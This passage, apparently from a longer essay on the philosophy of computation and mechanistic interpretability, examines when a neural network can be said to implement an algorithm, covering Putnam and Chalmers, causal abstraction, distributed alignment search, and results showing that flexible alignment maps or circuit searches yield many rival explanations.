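This conclusion doesn't follow if the random labels have no pattern. Even a probe powerful enough to answer the questions by itself would score at chance on new examples, because there would be nothing to learn. Hewitt and Liang avoided this problem by keeping each word's label fixed. In *Reasoning Theater*, a linear probe reached only 32%, so the successful probe computed something that a weighted sum could not. The control doesn't show how much it computed.

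Another kind of control replaces the trained network with a partly random one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) fitted linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small language model, pythia-160m, and did the same for 100 copies that kept the trained token vectors but had random weights in their layers. At the last layer of these copies, the probes still explained about 38% of the variation in coordinates. The token vectors already contain a good deal of geographic information, so the probes are evidence about the trained layers only to the extent that they predict better from the trained network than from the copies.

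### Requiring the right behaviour in other circumstances

A rock at temperature T warms up in the morning but may cool down from the same temperature in the evening. Many philosophers therefore require a mapping to hold also in circumstances that did not arise. Chalmers argues that Putnam matched only a trace of the automaton, meaning the states it visits on one run, but the automaton also has rules for the states it never visited.

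The chess-playing transformer does not meet this requirement. The mapping f assigns nothing to the vectors that the prompt "36+58=" produces. A real chess program would also continue correctly from any position placed in its memory, but if a researcher overwrote h₁₀ with h₂₀, the transformer's eleventh layer would not produce h₂₁, because its weights differ from those of the twenty-first.

But an object can meet this requirement if it contains a clock and a dial. The clock runs through a series of states whatever happens around it, and the dial stays wherever it is set. With the dial at 1, the clock's ticks stand for the automaton's run from its starting state. With the dial at 2, they stand for a run from a state that the first run missed, and so on until every state is covered. This mapping satisfies all the hypothetical transitions. Chalmers thinks most physical objects contain something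 that can serve as a clock and a dial, so most objects still implement every automaton without inputs.

Inputs make this construction harder, but Chalmers showed that it can still work. If an object records all its inputs, each input history leaves it in a different state, and one can map that state to the one the automaton would have reached after the same history. If the object also has a dial and produces the right outputs, it implements every automaton that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. For example, a machine with a record and a dial that outputs 0 for every number also implements a machine that tests whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way.

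A transformer already has the record of its inputs, because the software keeps vectors computed from all the earlier tokens while the model writes a reply, and different texts leave different vectors. Any unused memory cell can serve as the dial. A model that always adds correctly therefore passes this test for every method of addition that gives the same outputs at the same points. The test can rule out that the model is playing chess, but it can't show which method of addition the model uses. Chalmers's remedy is to require separate physical parts that affect one another in the right ways.

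### Requiring a mapping that does not do the work

Somebody had to run the chess program before they could build the chess mapping. Jack Copeland objected in 1996 that Putnam's mappings are all made after the fact. The mapping should be fixed first, and the computation then used to predict what the system will do. Manheim makes the same objection in *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, using a list of whole numbers. One can match step 1 of any program to the number 1, step 2 to the number 2 and so on, but the numbers contribute nothing, because the computing happened when someone made the list. With a chip, by contrast, engineers fix which voltages count as 1 before anyone chooses a program.

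Readers who commented on Manheim's post objected that writing down a mapping does not change what the popcorn or the rock does, and that a mathematical mapping exists even if nobody has stated it. They have a point about what it means for a mapping to exist. But the reply need not depend on who computed what, because it can rest on a fact about the mapping itself. Extending the chess mapping by one step requires working out the next chess state, and the activations do not help with that.

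Taken strictly, the requirement would also forbid probes, because researchers train them on labels worked out beforehand. A more reasonable version allows such training but requires the finished mapping to work on new inputs without further help, and to be simple compared with the computation it is supposed to reveal. Researchers have no agreed measure of simplicity. This matters because a 2025 theorem shows that, under fairly mild assumptions, mappings of unlimited flexibility can match any network to any algorithm.

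### Requiring the physical facts to depend on the output

In the late 2021 post *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel define running a program without requiring anyone to choose a mapping between states. They consider an idealised agent that is uncertain about both the physical world and what programs output. Roughly, the world runs a program if the physical facts would have been different had the program's output been different. *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* gives the example of 7 × 9. If the state of the world is equally compatible with the answers 63 and 42, then nobody has multiplied the two numbers, whether on paper or by laying out 63 objects in a grid. For a program that outputs 0 or 1, Kosoy and Appel compare the probabilities of physical outcomes given each output. Suppose a lamp lights with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and 0.3 if it is 1. The two distributions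 differ by 0.6, so the probability that the program is not running is at most 0.4.

The rock's temperature would be the same whatever move the chess program recommended, so the rock gives no reason to think that the program is running. However, the original theory can't rule out that it is running. The theory only sets a lower limit on what the world computes, because some unexamined detail might depend on the program. *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* proposes a more conservative rule to remove this limitation. Whether a program counts as running also depends on what the agent is unsure of. An agent already certain of a program's output would count that output as a physical fact in any case, and Kosoy and Appel leave open whether there is an objective fact about which programs run.

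A further limitation, which matters more for language models, is that if two programs are known to always give the same output, the physical facts must depend on both outputs or on neither. A network that answers 95 because 36 and 59 make 95 therefore counts as running both the school method and the stored table. To tell them apart, one would have to check whether anything inside the network depends on intermediate results, such as the carried 1.

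## Implementation as matching causal structure

The carried 1 is one part of a larger state. Someone halfway through adding 36 and 59 by the school method has also written down a 5 and still has two digits to add. In Putnam's proof, each state of an automaton is a single item with no parts. Chalmers concedes that a rock can easily implement automata of this kind. His own account uses automata whose states have parts, and it requires the parts of the physical system to affect one another as the parts of the automaton do.

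### Chalmers's automata and Sprevak's objections

A combinatorial state automaton, or CSA, has states of the form [S₁, S₂, …, S_n]. Its rules fix the next value of each part, which can depend on all the old parts and on the input. By the definition that Chalmers published in 1996, a physical system implements a CSA if

1. its internal states divide into sub-states [s₁, s₂, …, s_n], with a mapping from each sub-state to the corresponding part of the CSA and similar mappings for inputs and outputs, and
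2. for every transition in the CSA's rules, being in a state and receiving an input that map to the start of the transition causes the system to enter a state and produce an output that map to its end.

Each part of the CSA must also correspond to an independent element of the physical system. Chalmers proposed that these elements should occupy separate regions of space.

This is much harder to satisfy than Putnam's conditions. A CSA with ten parts that can each take ten values has ten billion states, and a system implements it only if it would respond correctly in every one. A network that looked up sums in a stored table would presumably not implement the school method, because no part of it would hold the carry.

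Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, accepts these conditions as plausible requirements but finds the theory incomplete. One complaint is that CSAs distort other kinds of computation. Chalmers suggests describing a Turing machine as a CSA by listing the state of its head and the contents of every tape square in one vector. The CSA gives the right outputs, but it no longer distinguishes the head, which controls the process, from the tape, which holds the data. A Turing machine at square 1 must also pass every square in between to read square 15,000, whereas any part of a CSA can depend directly on any other. Special markings on the CSA could restore these features, but other architectures would need different, incompatible ones.

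Transformers raise the same difficulty. An attention head can read any earlier position directly, which suits a CSA better than a Turing machine. But a CSA that listed weights and activations in a single vector would not distinguish what training fixed from what depends on the current text.

Sprevak also asks what a mapping is. If mappings require mathematical objects to exist, or depend on somebody's mind, then implementation does too. The same worry arises wherever people match physical things to mathematical ones, including in measurement. Sprevak thinks this generality doesn't make the worry less serious, but the worry gives no reason to prefer a rival theory that also uses mappings.

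The most damaging objection is that Chalmers may not have excluded the rock. One can turn any CSA into an automaton without parts by encoding its whole state as a single number, the product of the first prime raised to the power S₁, the second raised to the power S₂ and so on. The state [3, 1, 2] becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600. Every number has only one factorisation into primes, so the encoding loses nothing. Writing states as vectors is therefore not enough to exclude the rock, and Chalmers's argument depends on the requirement that the parts be independent.

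Sprevak argues that separate regions of space are neither necessary nor sufficient for independence. They are not necessary because radio waves can carry several values at different frequencies in the same place, and a computer can move a value to another memory location without disturbing the computation. They are not sufficient because we could divide even a rock into neighbouring regions. By Putnam's argument, each region goes through the states of any automaton we choose, and we can label whatever happens at the borders as signals between the regions. The rock then seems to implement any CSA.

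This construction covers only a single run. Sprevak writes that extending it to other circumstances is not hard, but doesn't extend it. A rock would probably fail at this step, since if someone warmed one region, its neighbours would have to change exactly as the CSA's rules require. Even if a rock does fail there, Chalmers still needs an account of independence that doesn't rely on location. Sprevak would look for one in what the parts represent.

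### Causal models and interventions

Geiger and colleagues develop Chalmers's idea by asking what happens when someone changes one part of a system and leaves the rest alone. They describe both the system and the computation as causal models. A causal model has a set of variables, and each variable X has a mechanism F_X, a function that computes the value of X from the values of other variables. Running the model means starting with the inputs and computing the other variables in order.

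Their main example is a circuit for a task that the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation. Two squares and two smiling faces count as a yes because both pairs match. A square with a circle and a smiling face with a frowning one also count as a yes, because neither pair matches. The circuit has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each of which is 0 or 1:

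B₁ = [A₁ = A₂],  B₂ = [A₃ = A₄],  C = [B₁ = B₂]

The square brackets give 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false.

A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. For example, setting B₂ to 1 makes the circuit behave as if the second pair matched, whatever A₃ and A₄ are. An interchange intervention sets a variable to the value it takes on a different input. Suppose a network is adding 36 and 59, and researchers replace the activations they think hold the carry with the corresponding activations from 31+52, which has no carry. If the network uses the school method, it should now answer 85 instead of 95. That answer would be evidence that the network uses those activations as the carry, which correct sums alone could not provide.

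Let L be the detailed model, H the simpler one, τ a mapping from the states of L to the states of H, and ω a mapping from interventions on L to interventions on H. Then H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L_i is the model L after intervention i. One can intervene on the detailed model, run it and translate the result, or one can translate the intervention and run the simple model. The equation requires both routes to end in the same place.

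A constructive abstraction is a special case in which each variable X of H corresponds to its own set Π_X of variables in L, and a function π_X maps the values of those variables to values of X. The sets do not overlap, and some variables of L may belong to none of them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, show that every such abstraction can be built from three operations: dropping variables, merging the remaining ones into groups, and merging values within each group.

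### A small network that compares pairs

Geiger and colleagues give a small neural network for Premack's task. Its units use the function ReLU(n) = max(0, n), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The first layer takes differences between the inputs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄),  h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The second layer and the output are

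k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄),  k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)
k₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂),  k₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)
y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

The network answers yes if y is 0 and no if y is positive.

To align the circuit with the network, match each Aᵢ to xᵢ, B₁ to the pair {h₁, h₂}, B₂ to the pair {h₃, h₄}, and C to y. B₁ counts as 1 if h₁ and h₂ are equal, B₂ follows the same rule for h₃ and h₄, and C counts as 1 if y is 0. The four k units correspond to nothing in the circuit. Three ordinary runs and one intervention give these values:

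| Run | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | k₁, k₂, k₃, k₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, 0, 0, 1 (neither pair matches) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes |
| Input 0, 0, 1, 1 (both pairs match) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes |
| Input 1, 1, 0, 1 (only the first pair matches) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| Input 1, 0, 0, 1, with h₁ and h₂ taken from the run on 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |

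The network outputs yes for each of the two inputs used in the intervention, but no when the intervention combines the first half of one with the second half of the other. The circuit predicts this result because the intervention sets B₁ to 1 and leaves B₂ at 0. If the network merely stored the right answer for each input, there would be no reason to expect this result.

The last two weights have to be −0.99. If they were +0.99, the first input would give y = 1.98 and the network would wrongly output no. The subtraction matters more when the inputs can be any numbers, because the two pairs can then differ by different amounts. With inputs 3, 1, 5 and 4, the differences are 2 and 1, so k₁ + k₂ is 1 although neither pair matches. Subtracting 0.99 × (2 + 1) brings the total below zero, and the network correctly outputs yes.

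*Causal Abstraction* describes a larger network built on the same plan, which represents each of three shapes as two random numbers. The 81 possible inputs give 6,561 combinations for interventions on one intermediate variable and 531,441 for interventions on both. The accompanying code confirms that the network and the algorithm agree on every combination.

The alignment does not cover every possible state of the network. No input makes h₁ and h₂ both 1, but a researcher could set them that way. The rule for B₁ would then count the first pair as matching, because the two values are equal, while the rest of the network would treat it as not matching. The mapping therefore has to stay undefined for this combination. Constructive abstraction allows such gaps because it concerns only values that the network reaches on some input, so it does not guarantee what the network does when someone forces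 it into a state it never reaches by itself.

### Looking for variables in other coordinates

Training seldom gives each step its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes AND:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂
output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

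The network's answer is "true" if its output is positive. The proposed algorithm copies the two inputs into variables V₁ and V₂, and its answer is "true" if both are true. Suppose we align V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂. On the input (0, 1), h₁ is −0.34 and h₂ is 0.94. If we replace h₁ with 0.60, its value on the input (1, 1), the answer should become "true" according to the algorithm, because V₁ and V₂ are now both true. But the network's output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so its answer is still "false" and the alignment fails, even though the network computes AND correctly on every input.

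The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20°. Rotating it back recovers x₁ and x₂. Replacing x₁ with its value from (1, 1) and then rotating by 20° again gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. The output is 0.08, which counts as "true", as predicted.

Geiger and colleagues call such a re-description a translation. It maps the states of a model one-to-one onto the states of a model with new variables, so no information is lost. Setting one of the new variables usually means changing several of the old ones together. They call H an abstraction-under-translation of L if H is a constructive abstraction of some translation of L. Their "No Computation without Abstraction" principle is that L implements H only if this relation holds.

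This account also defines Chalmers's independent parts without referring to location. *Causal Abstraction* lists two conditions that interventions on separate variables satisfy. Setting two different variables has the same effect in either order, and setting the same variable twice leaves only the later setting in effect. Translated variables satisfy both conditions even when they share all their neurons, just as radio signals at different frequencies can be set independently while sharing the same space.

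However, the principle does not limit which translations are allowed, and Geiger and colleagues give an awkward example. A second circuit computes D₁ = [A₁ = A₂], computes the final answer D₂ directly from all four inputs, and copies D₂ to the output. None of its variables compares only A₃ with A₄. But defining B₂ as [D₁ = D₂], which is 1 exactly when A₃ and A₄ are equal, translates the second circuit into the first. Setting B₁ to 1 in the second circuit then requires fixing D₁ at 1 and rewiring D₂ to depend only on A₃ and A₄.

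Many people would deny that the second circuit carries out the first one's algorithm. Geiger and colleagues attribute this intuition to our standards for good explanations, and are inclined to accept that the second circuit does carry out the algorithm. A serious drawback of their position is that, without limits on translations, nearly any network implements nearly any algorithm that gives the same answers.

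### Finding the rotation by training

Nobody could guess the right rotation for a layer with thousands of numbers. *Finding Alignments* introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns one. The researcher chooses a layer, an algorithm, and the number of coordinates to give each of the algorithm's variables. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the layer's activations, h_base and h_source.
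2. Apply a rotation R to both, replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate back.
3. Continue the forward pass from the mixed activations, and compare the output with what the algorithm predicts for the same exchange.
4. Adjust R to bring the two closer together, leaving the network's own weights alone.

As a formula, the second step is

h_new = R⁻¹[(1 − m) · Rh_base + m · Rh_source]

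where m is a list with a 1 for each chosen coordinate and a 0 for the others. The remaining coordinates can hold activity that the algorithm does not mention, for which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reserves a separate subspace. Interchange accuracy is the share of these exchanges after which the network gives the predicted output. If the base and source are always the same input, the exchange changes nothing, and interchange accuracy is just the network's accuracy on the task.

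The first experiment in *Finding Alignments* used a simple feed-forward network that had learned Premack's task perfectly. The search found no set of neurons that could serve as B₁ or B₂. After a learned rotation of the activations, interchange accuracy was 100%. The coordinates for "this pair matches" could not be split into one part for each object, which suggests that the network had computed the relation and was no longer just representing the objects.

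In the second experiment, a language model judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". DAS again reached 100%, this time for a variable recording whether the first word entails the second. But these coordinates did split into a representation of each word. The network stored the two words separately, and exchanging both at once affects the answer in the same way as exchanging the relation between them. Checking whether the coordinates split matters because even perfect interchange accuracy may fail to distinguish a result from the inputs needed to compute it.

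*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with seven billion weights. The task was to judge whether a price lay between two amounts. The researchers let the entries of m take any value between 0 and 1, so training also determined how many coordinates a variable needs, which had previously required a search by hand. They found that Alpaca's activations matched a procedure with two true-or-false variables: whether the price was above the lower limit, and whether it was below the upper limit. A procedure that measures how far the price is from the midpoint matched less well.

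In a 2025 benchmark by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, DAS located the variables of proposed algorithms better than competing methods. Features from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for dividing activations into nameable pieces, did no better than individual neurons. DAS has the advantage of training on the outcomes that the proposed algorithm predicts, but this also creates a risk, because a flexible search can find coordinates that work only on the training inputs.

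Restricting the search to rotations and other linear maps reduces this risk. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a non-linear map, although researchers have found such variables in small networks. One small network that learned to repeat sequences used a vector's direction to store each symbol's identity and the vector's magnitude to store the symbol's position in the sequence. The lack of examples in large models is weak evidence that none exist, because most researchers have looked only with linear tools.

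A better check is whether the variables help to predict what the model does on new kinds of input. Jing Huang and colleagues tested this in 2025, using only linear maps. In the price task, for example, the new inputs might give amounts in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. They either checked whether the model still computed the relevant variables on the new input, or used the variables' values to predict whether its answer would be right. Geiger and colleagues report that this worked on variants of a task where other prediction methods can fail. Roughly, the model succeeded when it applied a procedure it already had to the new input.

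### From the chip to the algorithm

In these definitions, L and H are both mathematical models. A network is also a mathematical object, so researchers can apply the definitions directly when they ask which algorithm it carries out. But to show that a chip implements the network, they first need a causal model of the chip. Critics can object that Geiger and colleagues do not explain what makes such a model true of the chip, which leaves the old problem of how matter relates to mathematics unsolved.

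Their view of causation supplies part of an answer. They understand causes in terms of what would happen if someone intervened, so a causal model of a chip is correct if physically changing the chip's charges has the effects the model predicts. Engineers can test this. The view leaves open which physical quantities may serve as variables, and someone who allowed any quantity, however contrived, would face Putnam's argument again.

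Given a reasonable model of the chip, the definitions work well for real hardware. A program may use one memory cell for several neurons in turn, but the model can treat the cell at each moment as a separate variable. If several chips hold copies of a vector, the copies can form a single set Π_X, with π_X undefined when they differ.

*Causal Abstraction* also notes that exact transformations can be chained if their mappings are compatible. If the network is an exact transformation of the chip's causal model, and an algorithm is an exact transformation of the network, then the algorithm is also an exact transformation of the chip's model. This is why researchers can study a network's algorithm without knowing anything about chips. In practice, the relation between chip and network is slightly inexact because chips round their results.

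### When the match is only approximate

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, and the strict definition has the odd consequence that no network could ever make a mistake in following its algorithm. For example, a network might do Premack's task correctly except that it treats one particular mismatched pair as matching. Under the strict definition, this network does not implement the circuit, but it perfectly implements a variant with the error written into the mechanism for B₂. Any other error could be written into a variant in the same way.

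Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons to attribute the simple circuit to this network anyway. If a larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and corrects it, the corrections bring the network closer to the simple circuit. Simpler algorithms may also be better for predicting what the network will do in new cases. Neither reason is part of the definition of implementation, so anyone who accepts them has to allow that implementation comes in degrees, or that attributing an algorithm depends partly on what one wants to explain.

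*Causal Abstraction* allows for degrees of abstraction. One chooses a measure of similarity between states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a way to summarise the results, such as an average. H is an approximate abstraction of L if the result passes a chosen threshold. Interchange accuracy, for example, scores each output as right or wrong and averages the scores.

These choices can change the conclusion. One example in *Causal Abstraction* compares the last digit of a sum with the sum of the last digits. The two are equal for the 55 of 100 possible digit pairs where nothing carries, and differ by 10 for the other 45. They match 55% of the time by one measure and differ by an average of 4.5 by another. If the tests used only digits below 5, the match would look perfect.

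An interchange accuracy also needs a baseline. In Premack's task with random binary inputs, B₁ is 1 half the time, so replacing it with its value from another random input changes the correct answer in only half the cases. An intervention that had no effect on the network would therefore score 50%. The pattern of failures matters too. A network that scores 90% as an implementation of the school method of addition may be a noisy version of the method if it fails on a random tenth of the tests, but if it fails on every test that involves a carry, it lacks the step that makes the method work.

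## When any network can be matched to any algorithm

Distributed alignment search rotates a network's activations and looks for an algorithm's variables among the new coordinates. But Geiger and colleagues' definition of implementation allows any invertible re-description of the activations, and rotations are a tiny fraction of these. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls such a re-description an alignment map. It proves that if any alignment map is allowed, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task, as long as the network is large enough and meets a few technical conditions. A network that adds correctly would then implement the school method, a stored table and every other correct method of addition.

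The theorem is harder to dismiss than Putnam's argument about rocks because Putnam matched only the states of a single run, whereas the theorem's maps also give the right result for every interchange intervention. Interpretability researchers had turned to interventions partly because probes could be misleading.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem has five assumptions:

1. One could list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ended. Texts made from a fixed vocabulary satisfy this.
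2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so every layer still determines what the input was.
3. At every layer, and for every possible output, some activation vector would make the rest of the network give that output, with a higher score than any rival.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have a coordinate of its own, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, and every layer has at least one coordinate left over.
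5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

The second assumption is plausible for transformers. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies it with probability one, if its numbers have unlimited precision. The third assumption can fail in language models. The last vector has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens, so some tokens may never be able to get the top score. Andreas Grivas and colleagues found in 2022 that this rarely happens in practice.

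The fifth assumption limits the theorem to algorithms that give the same outputs as the network. The map re-describes only the layers between input and output, so a network that adds numbers can't be matched to a chess program.

### How the proof builds a map

The proof constructs a map for each layer in order. Only countably many activation vectors can arise in a layer, while there are uncountably many real numbers. The map can therefore give each vector new coordinates, any one of which identifies the whole vector.

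Suppose the inputs are sums of two numbers below 100, and a layer has two new coordinates, the first meant to represent the carry and the second left over. The map might send the activations for 36+59 to (0.3659, 0.3659) and those for 31+52 to (0.3152, 0.3152). One can work out the carry from the first coordinate because its digits give both numbers in the sum, as 0.3659 does for 36+59.

Exchanging the carry means putting the first coordinate of 31+52 into the run on 36+59. This gives (0.3152, 0.3659), a pair that no ordinary input produces, so the map can send it back to any activation vector not already in use. The school method gives 85 after this exchange, so we choose a vector from which the rest of the network outputs 85. The third assumption guarantees that one exists. Because the network's scores change continuously with its activations, all vectors close enough to that one also lead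 to 85, and there are enough of them for every new combination to get its own. The last step extends the map to vectors that never occur, which makes it invertible everywhere.

Even if the network looked up its sums in a table and never carried a digit, this construction would still yield a map under which it uses the school method. Whoever builds the map must work out what the algorithm predicts for every exchange and find activations that make the network output it. The map then stores the results. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting.

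The theorem establishes only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map would work on new inputs. The proof also relies on numbers with unlimited digits. On a real chip, a 16-bit coordinate has at most 65,536 values, which is enough to identify each of the 10,000 sums in the example but not each possible text. The proof needs maps that scatter neighbouring vectors arbitrarily, so it does not apply to rotations.

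### Learning the maps in practice

Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn alignment maps with the usual training procedure, comparing three kinds. The identity map leaves the neurons unchanged, and a search picks some of them for each variable. The linear maps were orthogonal matrices, which include rotations and reflections. The non-linear maps were reversible neural networks, or RevNets, which can be run backwards exactly. Adding layers or neurons to a RevNet makes the map more powerful.

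The first experiment used Premack's task of judging whether two pairs show the same relation, and a feed-forward network with three layers of 16 neurons. When the map was a rotation, the match to the algorithm that compares each pair separately became much worse in the third layer. When the map was a ten-layer RevNet, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. The comparisons' apparent tendency to be easier to locate early in the network thus depended on the kind of map. The most powerful maps also reached over 80% interchange accuracy on untrained networks with random weights, compared with about 50% for always giving the same answer.

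Another experiment is more telling, because the researchers knew which algorithm the network used. The task was to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", where P, Q and R each say whether two objects are equal. One algorithm works out "P and Q" and "Q and R" and combines them with "or". Another works out Q and "P or R" and combines them with "and". The answers are always the same. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the first algorithm's variables in its second layer, and another to hold the second algorithm's. Interchange accuracy at that layer was roughly as follows:

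| Network trained to use | Map | "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" | "Q and (P or R)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" | Rotation | perfect | 75% |
| "Q and (P or R)" | Rotation | 65% | perfect |
| Either | RevNet | perfect or nearly so | perfect or nearly so |

Rotations identified the right algorithm in both networks, and the RevNets could not tell the two algorithms apart.

The language-model experiments used a task called indirect object identification. Each sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the correct next word is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the two names counted as answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The models came from the openly available Pythia family and had 31 million to 410 million weights.

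Only the two larger models ever learn this task, yet models of every size matched the algorithm perfectly under a RevNet map when their weights were random. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer RevNet matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training began. RevNets with one or two layers succeeded only later in training, and rotations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

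A model that fails a task can still match an algorithm that solves it, although the theorem does not cover this case. Interchange accuracy scores the model's answer after an exchange, and the map helps determine which activations the model receives. A powerful map can learn to supply activations that lead to the right name, even when the model gets the sentence wrong on its own. Interchange accuracy well above the model's ordinary accuracy is therefore a sign that the map has learned the task. This sometimes happened even when the map was a rotation.

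Training did not always find an accurate map. For Premack's task, Sutter and colleagues tried an algorithm whose only internal variable is a copy of the first object. Interchange accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem suggests a perfect map should exist. With 1.28 million training examples, a RevNet did not exceed 55% even on those examples. With 1,000 examples it passed 99%, presumably by memorising them.

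The activations still carried the information about the first object, since no two of 1.28 million inputs gave the same activations. But the network had pushed together inputs that agree on both comparisons. By the third layer, the smallest distance between inputs that disagree on a comparison was about 45 times the smallest distance between inputs that agree on both, up from about twice at the input. A map that recovers the first object has to magnify tiny differences that the network has nearly discarded. Geiger and colleagues remark that reversible networks could not learn the maps that the theorem guarantees. Their remark holds for this algorithm but not for most of the others tried.

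### Counting the explanations of one small network

Rival explanations can also arise without powerful maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every part of it.

They searched in two ways. The first starts with circuits, as many interpretability researchers do. They deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 sub-networks, or circuits, that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 such readings, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

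The second search begins with algorithms. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and there are 56 such formulas at the depth considered. The search tested only two, looking for groups of neurons that could serve as the intermediate gates. It found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, not counting those contained in larger ones, and each algorithm had at least one.

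Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and under 2% had exactly one mapping. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the numbers, but the effect levelled off at about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that performed those layers' part of the task.

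The totals overstate the conflict between some of these explanations. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network with two copies of a signal has it in both places. The circuit test is also lenient. A sub-network can compute XOR after everything else has been deleted even if the whole network doesn't rely on it, and they suggest that a stricter test should also justify leaving the other components out. But duplicate signals don't explain why two different algorithms both passed every intervention. Contrived maps don't explain it either, because the search used groups of ordinary neurons.

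### Allowing only linear maps

Most researchers who use alignment maps allow only rotations or other linear maps. This restriction makes sense because each neuron in the next layer starts from a weighted sum, so it can easily use information that a weighted sum can extract. Information that takes a ten-layer RevNet to extract may be useless to later layers. The restriction also worked in the experiment with P, Q and R, where rotations picked out the algorithm each network had learned.

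The drawback is that some networks don't store their variables linearly. One example is the small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences, using layered codes that Róbert Csordás and colleagues call "onion" representations. A GPT-style model trained on moves in the board game Othello was proposed as another example, but it turned out to have a linear code for slightly different variables. Kenneth Li and colleagues at first needed non-linear probes to read the board from the model's activations. Neel Nanda and colleagues later read it with linear probes by labelling each disc as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white.

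Language models also arrange some concepts, such as the days of the week, in a circle. A circle lies in a plane, so a rotation can still isolate it if the researcher gives the variable two coordinates instead of one.

If a linear search fails, either the network doesn't use the algorithm or it stores the variables nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view for the Pythia models, because rotations worked better as the model's performance improved, but they admit that they cannot justify this formally. Restricting the search to linear maps also doesn't rule out the XOR network's rival explanations, since those needed no re-description.

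### Preferring the simplest map

Another option is to allow every map but favour simple ones. In *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (2019), the philosopher Tyler Millhouse proposed this for physical systems in general. He would rank rival computational interpretations of a system by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that specifies the interpretation. For a chip, the program only has to specify which voltages count as 1, but for a rock that supposedly plays chess, it has to contain the chess moves. The map in the proof of the theorem would rank poorly because it stores an answer for every exchange.

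There is no general procedure for calculating Kolmogorov complexity, and its value depends on the programming language. The choice of language matters little when one interpretation is vastly longer than the other, but it can change the ranking of two that are close. Practical substitutes have problems too. Counting adjustable numbers, for example, could rate a rotation as more complex than a small non-linear map. The largest Pythia model in these experiments has vectors of 1,024 numbers, and a rotation in that many dimensions has 523,776 independent angles.

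Simplicity also has to be weighed against accuracy. If a rotation gives 90% interchange accuracy and a two-layer RevNet gives 98%, nobody has a principled way to decide whether the extra eight points justify the more complicated map. Researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it. Comparisons between networks are more informative. In the Pythia experiments, the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as training went on, so training had changed something relevant to the task, even if no single score could show what.

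Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation of the XOR network. They also doubt that we should reject an explanation in favor of a completely different one just because the first involves one more neuron.

Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proposed a more concrete measure in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). One can prove how accurate a small model is by running it on every possible input, but the proof is very long. Someone who understands the model's mechanism can treat many inputs together and write a shorter proof. The proof's length, and how close its guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy, measure how much the explanation compresses. They tested this on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding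 of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees.

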